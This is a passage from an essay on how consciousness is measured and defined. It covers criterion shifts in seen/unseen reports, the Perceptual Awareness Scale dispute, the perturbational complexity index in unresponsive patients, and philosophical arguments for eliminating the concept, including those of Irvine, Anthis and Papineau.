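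The shift also distorts measurements of the brain. Neuroscientists often record brain activity on every trial, sort the trials into "seen" and "unseen", and treat the activity on the unseen ones as unconscious processing. On trials where a shape appeared but Ada said "unseen", her signal averages about −0.14 on the scale where a blank screen averages zero. Ben's averages about +0.20, because his higher criterion leads him to call some fairly strong signals "unseen". A neuroscientist would find more unconscious processing in Ben than in Ada, although their visual systems respond identically. Ben's "seen" trials also look stronger, at about 1.80 against Ada's 1.51, since only strong signals exceed his criterion. Fahrenfort and colleagues predicted both increases from a simulation and then found them in their volunteers' brain recordings.

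Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness'*, replied that they had never claimed the scale was free of criterion effects. They thought punishment could invalidate almost any psychological test. If experimenters fined people for every extraverted answer on a personality questionnaire, the results would reflect the fines instead of personality. They also objected to an instruction that told volunteers to choose the lowest step only if "100% convinced" that no square had appeared, because it asks about confidence, which may not be the same as experience.

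Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Response to comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity'*, pointed out that similar shifts occur without punishment, for example when targets become more frequent. They doubted that acknowledging the problem could make it disappear. They seem right about this, at least for studies that use "unseen" trials as evidence of unconscious processing. Studies that only compare clearer with less clear experiences are less affected, as Sandberg and Overgaard say, because a shifted criterion changes the size of the difference but rarely creates one.

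Both sides assume that the punished volunteers kept having the same experiences and only described them differently. Fahrenfort's group cites a poll in which about two thirds of consciousness researchers agreed that payoffs do not change conscious perception. The stability of d′ cannot prove them right, because d′ would be just as stable if the fines had also changed what people experienced.

### Confidence and bets

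In another approach, volunteers rate their confidence in each answer, or bet money on it, instead of describing their experience. If they do well on the task but their ratings or bets are no higher when they are right than when they are wrong, researchers infer that the perception was unconscious.

Researchers compare people's confidence with their accuracy over many trials. Suppose two people each answer 69 of 100 trials correctly. The first feels confident on 48 of her 69 correct trials and 9 of her 31 wrong ones, so her confidence is a useful guide to her accuracy. The second feels confident on 35 of his correct trials and 16 of his wrong ones, about half of each, so his confidence is no guide to whether he was right. Only the first has insight into how she is doing, which researchers describe as higher metacognitive sensitivity.

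Michel warns against reading single ratings literally, because people press the wrong button, get bored, or feel obliged to use the whole scale. He writes that if somebody offered him $100 for every "guess" response, he would always answer "guess", and a naive researcher would have to conclude that the money had made his perception unconscious. Using the whole pattern of ratings avoids this mistake, but researchers can then no longer say whether a person was conscious of the stimulus on any particular trial. Betting has its own bias, because some people hate losing money more than others do.

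Measures of confidence can also conflict with what people report experiencing. *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* mentions a patient who reported being colour-blind after damage to the back of his brain. He nevertheless did well at telling colours apart, and his confidence closely tracked his accuracy. He would therefore count as conscious of colour on a confidence measure, although he reported seeing none. Some researchers believe him, while others suspect that traces of colour experience remained. Conflicts like this are part of why the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine doubts that the different measures all measure the same thing, an argument Wiese (2018) discusses in *Toward a Mature Science of Consciousness*.

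Suppose a third volunteer, Clara, joins the earlier experiment. She guesses on every trial whether a shape appeared, and she scores exactly as Ada did, with 69 per cent hits and 31 per cent false alarms. But after every guess she insists that she experienced nothing.

| Procedure | Clara's result | What researchers would usually infer |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | d′ = 1 | She perceives the shapes. Sceptics about unconscious perception add that she does so consciously. |
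| Seen/unseen report | "Unseen" 200 times | She is conscious of none of them. |
| Perceptual Awareness Scale | "No experience" 200 times | She has not had even a glimpse. |
| Bets, if she bets more when she is right | Some insight into her accuracy | She is conscious of at least some of them. |
| Bets, if she always bets the minimum | No pattern to analyse | Either she has no insight or she is reluctant to bet. |
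| Bedside examination | Awake and responsive | She is conscious, but the test does not concern the shapes. |

Clara may have blindsight, or she may have experiences so faint that she doesn't think they are worth mentioning. A better version of the confidence test can narrow this down. The experimenter shows her two of her own guesses and asks which is more likely to be correct. Because she has to pick one, the test can detect any insight she has even if she is timid about expressing confidence. But even if she picks well, someone who trusts her reports can say that she has a hunch without an experience, like Block's imaginary superblindsighter. Although the data in the table are complete and accurate, researchers would still need a theory to say whether Clara is conscious of the shapes.

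### Does the Perceptual Awareness Scale measure consciousness?

Thermometer makers had to ask whether the expansion of mercury tracked temperature or something else. Consciousness researchers face the same coordination problem with their scales. In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, Michel argued that the Perceptual Awareness Scale has not solved it. Earlier critics had doubted that people describe their experiences accurately. Michel is willing to suppose that they do, but he doubts that a report of how clear an experience was measures how conscious the person was.

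He relies on a distinction between what somebody experiences and their consciousness of it. Just as the experience of looking at green wallpaper isn't itself green, he argues, something may look blurred or faint to a person who is fully conscious of it. A street looks much less clear in fog than in sunshine, yet few people would say that fog makes them less conscious. So when a volunteer moves from "brief glimpse" to "clear experience", she may have become more conscious of the shape, or the shape may have looked sharper to her, or both.

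Defenders of the scale can point out that people tend to choose the lowest step when they are guessing at chance and higher steps when they perform better. Agreement between methods often supports a measurement. Biologists, for example, trust electron microscopes partly because they show structures that light microscopes also show. But Michel thinks there is a simpler explanation for why ratings agree with performance. A sharper, stronger image is both easier to identify and natural to describe as clear, and this would be true even if consciousness did not come in degrees.

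Researchers disagree about which of two electrical brain responses is the signature of visual consciousness. One is a negative wave at the back of the head about 200 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, and the other is a positive wave further forward at about 300 milliseconds. Most studies that use the Perceptual Awareness Scale support the early wave. In one, activity at the back of the brain predicted people's ratings, while later activity at the front did not. Michel offers another interpretation that also fits the recordings, in which the early wave reflects the visual system making an image clear or unclear, and the image becomes conscious only with the later wave.

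Skóra, Del Pin and colleagues (2021), in *No validity without a theory*, replied that a measure can be valid or invalid only relative to a theory. The scale's makers assumed that awareness comes in degrees and that clarity reflects those degrees, and by that standard the scale measures what it should. They thought Michel had attacked the theory while claiming to attack the scale, without saying which theory he preferred. They also complained that he wrote of "levels of consciousness", which usually refers to states such as coma and wakefulness, when he meant how aware a person is of a particular thing.

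The complaint about wording is fair, but their main reply concedes a good deal. Michel argued only that reports of clarity may also reflect something other than awareness. He did not deny that awareness comes in degrees. If the scale is valid only for those who already accept that clarity and awareness go together, it can't help anyone choose between that theory and its rivals, and the dispute over the two brain waves is partly a dispute between those theories.

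In *The Perceptual Awareness Scale*, Overgaard and Sandberg (2021) also defended the scale, saying that people should choose its lowest step only if they had not even the "faintest sensation" that something had appeared. This answers the criterion problem more than Michel's. A theory that Overgaard developed with Peter Fazekas answers Michel better. It holds that the intensity, precision and stability of an experience make up its degree of awareness. If they are right, there is no further quantity for the scale to miss, and it is a mistake to ask how conscious somebody is of a shape apart from how clearly she experiences it. This position is coherent, and the foggy street is a problem for it, though perhaps not a decisive one, since a defender can say that a person in the fog is less aware of the street and more aware of the fog.

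The scale's wording is a separate problem. Schmidt and Biafora, in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, point out that "the stimulus" in its instructions is ambiguous. Volunteers might see that something flashed without seeing its colour, and the colour might be what affected their behaviour. The phrases about guessing and doubt also bring confidence into the ratings. *Studying unconscious processing*, a set of recommendations by 32 researchers, advises against relying on subjective measures alone. In January 2026, *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* agreed that researchers need several kinds of measure, but called it puzzling that the 32 recommended only this scale and forced-choice tasks. It also criticised researchers for changing the labels between experiments, which makes results hard to compare.

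Sensitivity raises the same theoretical problem. Suppose researchers want to know whether being conscious of a stimulus helps people remember it. Stimuli that people see consciously are usually also easier to detect, so better memory might come from the stronger signal. Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau therefore recommend comparing conscious and unconscious perception when signal strength is equal, which in practice means when performance is equal. They note that blindsight patients can guess correctly up to 90 per cent of the time without reporting any experience, so signal strength and consciousness can't be the same thing.

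Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, doubts that this settles the matter. Height can also change slightly while bone length stays the same, because people are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night. Yet it would be absurd to study whether height helps in basketball while holding bone length constant, since bone length makes up most of height. On global workspace theory, being conscious of something includes being able to use it in judgments such as telling one shape from another. If so, matching performance removes part of what is being studied. The method is safe only if that theory is false, so researchers can't use it to show that the theory is false.

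Unattended stimuli are hard to study with any of these procedures. Block describes someone who notices only at noon that a pneumatic drill has been running. If an experimenter asks her at 11.55 whether she hears anything, the question draws her attention to the drill and she says yes. A forced-choice task would also draw her attention to it. If the experimenter asks later, she has to rely on memory, and she may have forgotten an experience or may invent one. Every way of finding out whether she was conscious of the drill before she attended to it either changes her state or depends on her memory.

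Gamez (2014), in *The measurement of consciousness*, thinks scientists should openly assume that people can report every conscious state they have during an experiment. Scientists cannot prove this, but if unreportable experiences were common in the laboratory, comparing "conscious" with "unconscious" brain activity would be meaningless. He accepts that such experiences may exist outside experiments. The assumption is reasonable for volunteers who are awake and paying attention, but much harder to extend to people who can't report anything.

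### Patients who cannot answer

Doctors have to judge how conscious patients are every day. The Glasgow Coma Scale gives points for opening the eyes, speaking and moving, from 3 for no response to 15 for a fully alert patient. For patients who have come out of a coma but remain impaired, specialists use the more detailed Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. Its 23 items cover hearing, vision, movement, use of the mouth, communication and arousal, and range from reflexes to actions that require thought. Specialists mainly have to decide whether a patient is in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, or a minimally conscious state, in which the patient shows inconsistent but genuine signs of purpose, such as sometimes following a command.

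These scales measure behaviour, so they can miss consciousness in patients who are paralysed or deaf. Even patients who can respond do so unpredictably, and by a common estimate doctors misdiagnose about 40 per cent of them. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) examined each patient five times over two or three days and used the best result.

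The perturbational complexity index, or PCI, was an attempt to do without behaviour. It comes from the idea that in a conscious brain, many regions interact while each does something different. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, calculated it in four steps:

1. They gave the cortex a magnetic pulse through the skull and recorded the electrical response from 60 electrodes for 300 milliseconds.
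2. They estimated which parts of the cortex responded significantly at each moment, and wrote the result as a large grid of ones and zeros.
3. They compressed the grid, much as a computer compresses a file. The row 1111111100000000 has a short description (eight ones, then eight zeros), while 1011000101101001 more or less has to be spelled out.
4. They adjusted the result for the overall proportion of ones and zeros, because a nearly empty grid compresses easily for uninteresting reasons.

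The index is low if the pulse activates only one spot, and also low if the whole cortex responds in unison, because a uniform pattern compresses well. In one sleeping volunteer, a weak pulse caused a brief local response with an index of 0.21. A much stronger pulse caused a wave across most of the cortex, but the index was only 0.23. The same volunteer scored 0.51 when awake.

Healthy people who were awake all scored between 0.44 and 0.67. Everyone in dreamless sleep, or deeply sedated or anaesthetised with any of three drugs, scored between 0.12 and 0.31. Six vegetative patients scored in the unconscious range, between 0.19 and 0.31. Two patients with locked-in syndrome, who were fully aware but could communicate only by moving their eyes, scored between 0.51 and 0.62.

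Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, then looked for a threshold using 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious cases perfectly. This result calls for some caution because the researchers chose the cutoff to fit those same 150 people, but it also did well on patients whose data they had not used to choose it. Of 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 (94.7 per cent) scored above the cutoff. So did 9 of 43 patients whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative. Sinitsyn and colleagues applied the same cutoff in Moscow and found that 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 unresponsive patients scored above it.

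The index doesn't require anyone to say or do anything, but it still depends on reports, because Casarotto and colleagues used them to decide which people to count as conscious when setting the cutoff. They counted people who had been unresponsive as conscious if they described dreams on waking or after anaesthesia with ketamine. Someone who had an experience and forgot it would have gone into the wrong group, and this mistake would have shifted the cutoff. Any other brain measure calibrated this way has the same weakness. It can be more convenient and less noisy than reports, but it can't be better evidence than they were about what the cutoff means.

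The index has some support beyond the reports. Casali and colleagues started from a theory of why complexity should fall when consciousness is lost, and they found that it fell during sleep and under drugs that act on the brain in different ways. The index stays high under ketamine, when people lie still but later describe vivid experiences. A test that only detected unresponsiveness would have grouped them with the patients under propofol. Physicists came to trust their figures for charge because separate methods agreed in this way, though they had much more of this agreement. Some philosophers hope that scientists will eventually find the underlying nature of consciousness and use it to decide which measures were right.

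Reports, behaviour and PCI all agree about healthy people who are awake and people under deep anaesthesia, so few researchers would dispute these cases. But PCI can't help determine whether Clara experienced the shapes, because she would score about 0.55 either way, like any other alert volunteer.

Measures of consciousness are hard to check in unresponsive patients. The 9 patients in the 2016 study whose index was high had shown no sign of awareness at the bedside. The researchers suspect they were conscious but unable to show it, but a cutoff taken from people who could speak may not apply to badly injured brains. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for three of their four high-scoring unresponsive patients. One had become minimally conscious, and two had not improved. Brain measures also disagree with each other. Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues, in *Dissociations between spontaneous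 EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, found minimally conscious patients whose ordinary brain rhythms looked poor but whose PCI was high. Since these patients showed real, if fleeting, signs of awareness, PCI fits their behaviour better.

A more direct method is to give patients a task that needs no movement. In earlier studies, some patients answered yes-or-no questions in a brain scanner by imagining that they were playing tennis or walking around a house. In October 2026, Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* described a bedside version that uses ordinary scalp electrodes. Unresponsive patients in intensive care raised or lowered the pitch of a computer tone with their brain activity. According to Lenz's *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken* (2026), about one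 in three could do this, and those patients recovered markedly more often.

Success at such a task is strong evidence of access consciousness, because a patient who changes the tone on request has understood the request and is acting on it. Failure is much weaker evidence of its absence, since a patient may be conscious but deaf, confused or asleep during the test. The successful patients' better recovery rate could be because they were already conscious or because their brains were less damaged. Asking them afterwards may not settle whether they were conscious, because people who recover from a severe brain injury often remember little or nothing of their time in intensive care.

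## Should science stop using the word?

When an unresponsive patient changes the pitch of a computer tone on request, her doctor could record exactly that without using the word "conscious". Some philosophers think all scientists should work this way. They would keep the experiments and brain recordings but stop asking whether the results show consciousness.

*Eliminativism about consciousness* (Irvine and Sprevak, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of eliminativism. Entity eliminativists about consciousness believe that it does not exist. Discourse eliminativists believe that scientists should stop using the term, along with the concepts and research programmes that go with it, whether or not consciousness exists.

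Whether something exists and whether scientists should use the word for it are separate questions. Weeds exist, but botanists have no theory of weeds, because dandelions and bindweed have little in common except that people don't want them. The physicist Ernst Mach denied that atoms existed, but he wanted physicists to go on talking about them because it helped with predictions. Illusionists, the best-known group to deny that phenomenal consciousness exists, think that people misrepresent their own mental states as having a felt quality. Keith Frankish, the philosopher who popularised that label, doesn't think it follows that scientists must drop the word "consciousness".

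Discourse eliminativists, who want science to stop using the word "consciousness," need to show what is wrong with the term and offer a replacement that works at least as well. Irvine and Sprevak point out that scientists seldom change their practice until somebody offers them something better.

### The behaviourists' ban

Some of the first experimental psychologists tried to study experience directly, by training people to observe and describe their own. The method broke down when they disagreed about whether anyone can think without mental images. Edward Titchener's laboratory at Cornell reported images in every thought, while psychologists in Würzburg reported thoughts that had none. Neither side could inspect the other's experiences, so they had no way to settle the disagreement.

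In his 1913 manifesto for behaviourism, John Watson told psychologists to study only behaviour that anyone can observe. Many behaviourists never denied that people have experiences. B. F. Skinner wrote in 1953 that the objection to inner states was "not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant". If going without water reliably makes a rat thirsty, and thirst reliably makes it drink, a psychologist can predict the drinking from the hours without water and never mention thirst. An essay in The New York Review of Books says this method was fruitful at first, and blames philosophers for turning it into a theory about what exists.

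Skinner's shortcut works only if researchers lose nothing by skipping the middle step. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block figures and timed how long they took to decide whether both showed the same object. The times rose steadily with the angle between the two views, by about a second for every 60 degrees, as if people were turning a mental picture at a constant speed. The evidence consisted entirely of people's answers and response times, but the natural explanation involves something going on inside their heads. So psychologists could insist on public evidence and still talk about inner states.

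Most later critics of the word "consciousness" do not object to inner states. Churchland (1983), in *Consciousness*, started from the history of science, in which concepts that everybody relies on sometimes fail as evidence and theory change. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from burning things, and doctors once explained some illnesses by demonic possession. Churchland suggested that the concept of consciousness might go through a similar upheaval.

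### Languages without the word

In *Is consciousness important?* (1984), the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes distinguished four very different senses of "conscious" and argued that brain and behavioural scientists neither do nor should discuss the phenomena these cover in terms of "consciousness". She later added an argument about language. In *—, yishi, duh, um in zavest*, the Slovene translation of a 1988 paper, she begins by observing that "mind" and "conscious" are hard to translate into some languages, and that "conscious" has had its present range of meaning for barely three centuries. In 1651, Thomas Hobbes used the word to describe people who share knowledge of the same fact and so are "conscious of it one to another".

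Bayne reports that Wilkes found no synonym for "phenomenal consciousness" in ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian or English before the seventeenth century. The "yishi" of her title is perhaps the closest Mandarin comes, and "duh" and "um" are Croatian words that people have offered as translations of "mind". Spelled out, an argument for dropping the concept goes roughly like this:

1. If nobody could understand minds without the concept of consciousness, then people who had no word for it would have understood minds badly.
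2. The ancient Greeks had no word for it, and neither did English speakers before the seventeenth century.
3. Some of those people understood minds well. Aristotle wrote on perception and memory, and Shakespeare had written *Hamlet* by about 1601.
4. So people can understand minds without the concept of consciousness.

The conclusion is fairly plausible, but it concerns understanding in general, and a science may need concepts that playwrights can do without. Bayne grants that the lack of a synonym is not decisive by itself, since these languages also had no words for quarks or apoptosis (the process by which cells destroy themselves). The modern physical meaning of "energy" dates only from the nineteenth century, so it is newer than the word "conscious", but nobody proposes dropping "energy" for that reason.

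The Greeks also had words for pain, for dreams and for the taste of honey. If Wilkes is right, they lacked a single noun that covers all of these and nothing else. Her evidence therefore bears on whether these experiences belong in one category, but has little bearing on whether particular experiences are real. The English word "consciousness" makes the single category look more obvious than it may be.

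Bayne makes a similar point about a living language. He wrote his article in September 2026 from Santiago, Chile, where about 500 researchers had gathered to discuss questions such as whether babies, bees and bots are conscious. The word "rakizuam" in Mapudungun, an Indigenous language of the region, covers some of what "consciousness" does, but it also includes awareness of one's dependence on other people and nature. Bayne wonders how debates about other minds would have gone if Mapudungun had become the language of science.

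He suggests that researchers may have found those questions so intractable because "consciousness" does not belong in the language of science. A good scientific concept groups together things that share an underlying nature. "Consciousness" might group things that don't belong together, or leave out something that belongs with the rest. He also allows that it may turn out to group things correctly. Acting on his suspicion would require evidence that it does not.

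The four senses that Wilkes listed are some evidence of this, but scientists can fix a word with several senses by using a separate term for each. Physicists did this when they distinguished heat from temperature, which the Florentine experimenters had confused. Researchers have done the same with "conscious" by distinguishing wakefulness from awareness of a particular sight. Discourse eliminativists need to show that the confusion remains after everyone has drawn the obvious distinctions.

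### Irvine's argument from conflicting measures

Elizabeth Irvine tried to show this in her 2012 book *Consciousness as a Scientific Concept*. She confines herself to the methods that laboratories use to detect whether somebody is conscious of a stimulus. As Irvine and Sprevak present it, the argument has these steps:

1. Measures of consciousness regularly conflict. Forced-choice tasks credit people with seeing things that they deny seeing.
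2. No measure is both reliable and faithful to what people mean by "conscious". Forced choice is stable and free of bias but may detect only the processing of information. Reports come closer to what people mean, but they are unstable and easy to bias.
3. If researchers pick one measure anyway, they are defining consciousness by decree, which defeats the purpose of investigating it.
4. The brain mechanisms that the different measures pick out do not form one scientific kind, or even a tidy group of kinds.
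5. An unclear word leads researchers to talk past one another and to generalise from one phenomenon to a different one.
6. More specific terms would avoid these problems.
7. So scientists should stop using "consciousness".

The measure of consciousness that neuroscientists choose affects what they find in the brain. Suppose a volunteer sees 100 briefly flashed shapes, and says each time whether the shape was a square or a circle and whether she saw it. She names the right shape 80 times, and says "seen" on 40 of those trials and none of the others. One laboratory treats a right answer as the sign of consciousness, so it compares her brain activity on the 80 trials she got right with the other 20. Another goes by "seen" and compares 40 trials with 60. The 40 trials on which she was right but said "unseen" count as conscious in the first laboratory and unconscious in the second. Irvine found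 that generous measures, such as right answers, tend to point to early activity, which may be ordinary sensory processing, while strict ones point to later activity involved in attention and decisions.

One reply is that the conflict may be temporary. In 1750 nobody had a neutral way to choose between a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer. It would have been bad advice to tell their makers to stop arguing about temperature and speak only of "mercury readings" and "alcohol readings". A century later Regnault found a way to rule out some thermometers by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another.

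But the thermometers had an advantage over measures of consciousness. Mercury and alcohol thermometers differ by a few degrees in lukewarm water, but both rise when the water is heated. Measures of consciousness can give conflicting results about whether any consciousness is present, as they did for Clara, the imaginary volunteer.

Regnault's test would not help much here either. Reports fail it, since a small fine was enough to change how often Fahrenfort's volunteers reported a square. Forced choice does much better, but its critics object that it measures the wrong thing, not that it is inconsistent. So if we used a method that served physicists well, we would reject reports, the measure that seems closer to experience. In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, McKilliam raises the related worry that our limited access to consciousness may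 make it unusually hard to choose between rival theories of it.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from different mechanisms to different kinds of consciousness. Wedgwood measured temperature by how much clay shrank in the kiln, a quite different process from the expansion of mercury. His scale was wrong, and nobody concluded that temperature was two things. In the same way, finding different mechanisms behind forced choice and reports shows that the two methods respond to different things in the brain, but not that both things are consciousness. One method may be wrong, in which case its mechanism has no bearing on whether consciousness is a single kind.

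Irvine would say that researchers can't tell which one is mistaken. She is right for now, and her argument is a good reason for researchers to state which measure they used whenever they write "conscious". But they may eventually be able to tell, and banning the word would discourage them from trying.

### Anthis on vague words and precise questions

Irvine's doubts are about evidence, so better evidence might remove them. Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, argues that no amount of evidence could help. His argument ends in entity eliminativism, although it starts from the meanings of words:

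1. A property exists only if someone with all relevant knowledge and power could sort the vast majority of things by whether, and how far, they have it.
2. The usual definitions of consciousness, such as "what it is like" to be something, are too vague for anyone to sort things by them, however much that person knew.
3. So the property that people assume when they ask "Is this computer program conscious?" does not exist.

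Anthis doesn't dispute that someone who attends to her own toothache and says "this" is referring to something. But he denies that there is a general property, consciousness, that she could then correctly say a bat or a program has or lacks.

Many questions have answers that nobody will ever know. Anthis's examples are whether there is now a blue moon somewhere in the Andromeda galaxy, whose light takes millions of years to reach us, and whether any atom in the White House today was in the eggs George Washington ate on a particular morning in 1760. An all-knowing being could answer both, but according to Anthis, it could inspect every step of a computer program and still have no answer to whether the program was conscious, because the question does not specify what to look for.

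Some scientists find the question equally obscure. In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Fleming (2026) responded to a *Nature* article by Seth, Block and Tononi, which concluded that AI systems running on silicon are unlikely ever to be conscious. He wrote that he "can't really work out" what people mean when they say flatly that AI is or isn't conscious, unless the statements are shorthand for moral attitudes.

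Anthis's argument depends heavily on his definition of existence, and he admits that people who reject it may find the rest unpersuasive. The definition is also easier to satisfy than he suggests, because it only requires that the vast majority of things can be sorted. Mountains pass this test: there is no exact height at which a hill becomes a mountain, but anyone can see that Everest is a mountain and a teaspoon isn't. Most things in the universe are rocks, dust and stars, and if nearly everyone is right that none of them is conscious, consciousness passes too. Anthis says the argument would also work with a stricter definition, under which a being must be able to sort everything, but then mountains don't exist either.

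He could reply that philosophers don't even agree about rocks, since some believe that all matter has a trace of experience. The question is then whether those philosophers have a false belief about rocks or are just using a word differently. Most people would say they have a belief, and probably a false one. That view is hard to reconcile with the claim that "what it is like" gives an all-knowing being nothing to look for.

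Anthis also has to show that the usual definitions are vague, which is different from showing that they are uninformative. A word can have a definite meaning even if the people who use it can't explain it.

### Can researchers simply point to what they mean?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues against what he calls the "argument from undefinability", the claim that a field that can't define its subject has nothing to talk about. In *Consciousness is a great mystery. Its definition isn't*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he says his critics confuse a naive definition, which tells people which phenomenon to look at, with a scientific definition, which describes what the phenomenon really is. He thinks scientists need a naive definition before they begin, but that it would be unreasonable to demand a scientific one in advance. His example is Isaac Newton, who knew what he wanted when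 he asked for a glass of water, even though chemists didn't discover that water is H₂O until long after his death.

Hoel thinks consciousness researchers already share a naive definition. He quotes several, including the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, and each describes consciousness as experience, often with the same examples of toothache, chocolate or dreamless sleep. He also cites a bet Koch made with the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998 that researchers would find a clear neural correlate of consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023. Hoel argues that the two men could not have agreed that nobody had found one unless they agreed on what to look for.

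This is decent evidence that the researchers share a subject, but weaker evidence that the subject has clear limits. Two people can agree that nobody has found a cure for ageing while disagreeing about whether a wrinkle counts as ageing. Hoel admits that he is appealing to authority, but Bayne, who is as much an insider, writes that researchers have "never agreed" on what they mean.

A reader who commented on the essay at The Intrinsic Perspective (2023) found a flaw in the comparison with water. Newton could have reliably told which of a series of liquids were water, but nobody can reliably tell which babies, bees and bots are conscious. The reader overstates the difference a little, because people can sort many of their own states, and the reported states of others, as conscious or unconscious. But a chemist can test water from any source, while a consciousness researcher has to rely on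 creatures that can report their states.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has tried to make defining consciousness by pointing to examples more rigorous. Researchers can't break consciousness down into simpler ideas, as they can with "bachelor" and "unmarried man", and they can't define it by what it does without assuming an answer to one of the main open questions. So Schwitzgebel defines it by example. The clear cases include vivid sensations, mental images, felt emotions and dreams, while the clear non-cases include the immune system's response to a virus and the growth of insulation around nerve fibres. "Consciousness" then means the most obvious category that includes all the clear cases and none of the non-cases.

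A definition by example depends on which negative examples it includes. If I point to three rabbits and say "rabbit", then to a trout, a beetle and a pine tree and say "not rabbit", you could reasonably think that "rabbit" means mammal. Schwitzgebel sees the same danger with the hum of a refrigerator that someone hasn't noticed, which resembles Block's pneumatic drill. Listing the hum as a clear case of consciousness would assume an answer to a question still in dispute, but if it is on neither list, the word could mean all experience or only the experience a person attends to. Schwitzgebel hopes that one category will stand out anyway, as rabbits do for anyone who has seen a few.

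Irvine and Sprevak report Frankish's complaint that Schwitzgebel's definition is too thin to decide anything. Schwitzgebel deliberately avoids saying what his examples have in common beyond being examples of the same thing. This makes the definition easy to accept, even for an illusionist, who agrees that toothaches and dreams belong on the list but denies that they have the special felt quality that philosophers describe. Similarly, someone who believes in Zeus and someone who doesn't can point to the same flash of lightning and disagree about whether a god threw it.

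Frankish is right that a list of examples can't refute illusionism. But when the question is whether scientists should keep the word, it helps that the list contains so little theory. People could investigate lightning together once they agreed on which flashes they meant, even if they disagreed about whether Zeus caused them. A definition with more theory in it would have excluded anyone who rejected the theory. The more serious worry about Schwitzgebel's list is that it may not determine whether the word applies to anything that isn't on it.

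### Papineau on lobsters

David Papineau, a philosopher who believes that conscious states are physical states, took that worry further than anyone else. In *Theories of Consciousness*, he separates specific experiences, such as pain or the taste of chocolate, from the general property of being conscious. Feeling pain is one way of being conscious, just as being square is one way of having a shape. He thinks that the concepts of specific experiences are in reasonable order and that the trouble lies with the general property, which most theories of consciousness try to explain.

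His argument begins with how people test such theories. If a theorist proposes that conscious states are the ones with a certain feature, critics look for counterexamples among their own states. They ask whether people are ever inwardly aware of a state that lacks the feature, or never aware of some states that have it. Suppose humans turned out to have an ultrasonic sense that guided their actions but that they could neither notice in themselves nor imagine. A theory would count as a failure if it implied that this sense was conscious.

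Papineau finds this puzzling. The test checks a theory against the states that people can think about from the inside, but the theory is supposed to cover everything that is felt. Cats and one-year-old children presumably can't reflect on their pains, but it makes little sense to conclude from the meaning of "conscious" that their pains don't hurt. So the word can't mean inward awareness. At best, inward awareness can supply a sample of conscious states, which scientists would study to find what all conscious states have in common, as chemists did with samples of water.

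Scientists had more than samples of water to go on. They already knew that water is wet, colourless and odourless, and that it freezes and boils, so they could look for whatever makes a substance behave like that. Similarly, they knew that temperature rises when something absorbs heat and evens out when hot and cold things touch. Papineau thinks nobody has comparable advance knowledge of what consciousness in general does. Pain makes people avoid damage, but pain, the taste of chocolate and a mood of vague sadness have no known function in common.

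Suppose scientists finish studying humans and find that every state people are inwardly aware of involves brain oscillations of 35 to 75 cycles a second and represents the world in a certain way that guides decisions. One theorist says consciousness is the oscillation and another says it is the representing. No human case could refute either theory. Scientists then examine a lobster that represents its surroundings in that way but lacks the oscillations. Even if they learned everything about the lobster, they would not know which theory to apply, because nothing in the concept of consciousness favours one feature over the other.

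People resist this conclusion because they picture inner awareness as a scanner that searches the mind for states with a special glow. Papineau compares this to a naive television viewer who believes that cameras detect a luminance given off by certain events, when any event can appear on television if somebody points a camera at it. Likewise, he thinks, any brain state would seem "like something" if it were connected in the right way to introspection and imagination, and that connection is enough to explain why some states seem that way and others don't.

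Papineau infers that the concept is too vague to settle whether lobsters are conscious, "however much scientific knowledge becomes available". According to *No way into Moggy's mind*, a Times Higher Education review of his later book, his favourite comparison is with the question of whether he himself is bald. In his view, not even an omniscient God could decide whether an octopus feels pain, because there is no hidden fact to know. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, he says that science can still discover many exciting things about human consciousness but can't pinpoint the material property that constitutes being conscious.

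Many people feel that baldness is a poor comparison. A man can have so little hair that the word "bald" half applies, but it's very hard to imagine that a lobster in boiling water half feels something, or that it neither feels something nor feels nothing. Papineau answers that the lobster's own state is perfectly definite and the vagueness lies in whether our concept applies to it, just as a scalp has an exact number of hairs even if nobody can say whether it is bald. The answer is consistent, but hard to believe while thinking about the lobster. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts*, a 2006 article in *Dialectica*, concluded that his argument for this vagueness fails.

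The argument in *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) depends on physicalism, which Papineau assumes from the start. If experience were something over and above brain processes, as Chalmers thinks, the lobster would either have it or lack it, and the concept would refer to something definite after all.

He has since applied the same approach to the dispute over whether phenomenal consciousness exists. In *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, Brown and Papineau point out that illusionists and physicalists of Papineau's kind agree completely about what the world contains, and differ only over whether any of it should be called phenomenal consciousness.

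If Papineau is right, most laboratory work can carry on unchanged. Its volunteers are awake adults who can notice and imagine their own experiences, and he accepts calling such people conscious. The vagueness affects newborns, lobsters and machines, the cases that Bayne's colleagues find intractable. For these, Papineau suggests asking about specific experiences instead. He guesses that scientists could show that cows feel pain, though even the question of whether lobsters feel pain may have no definite answer.

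### What would replace the word, and what would go with it

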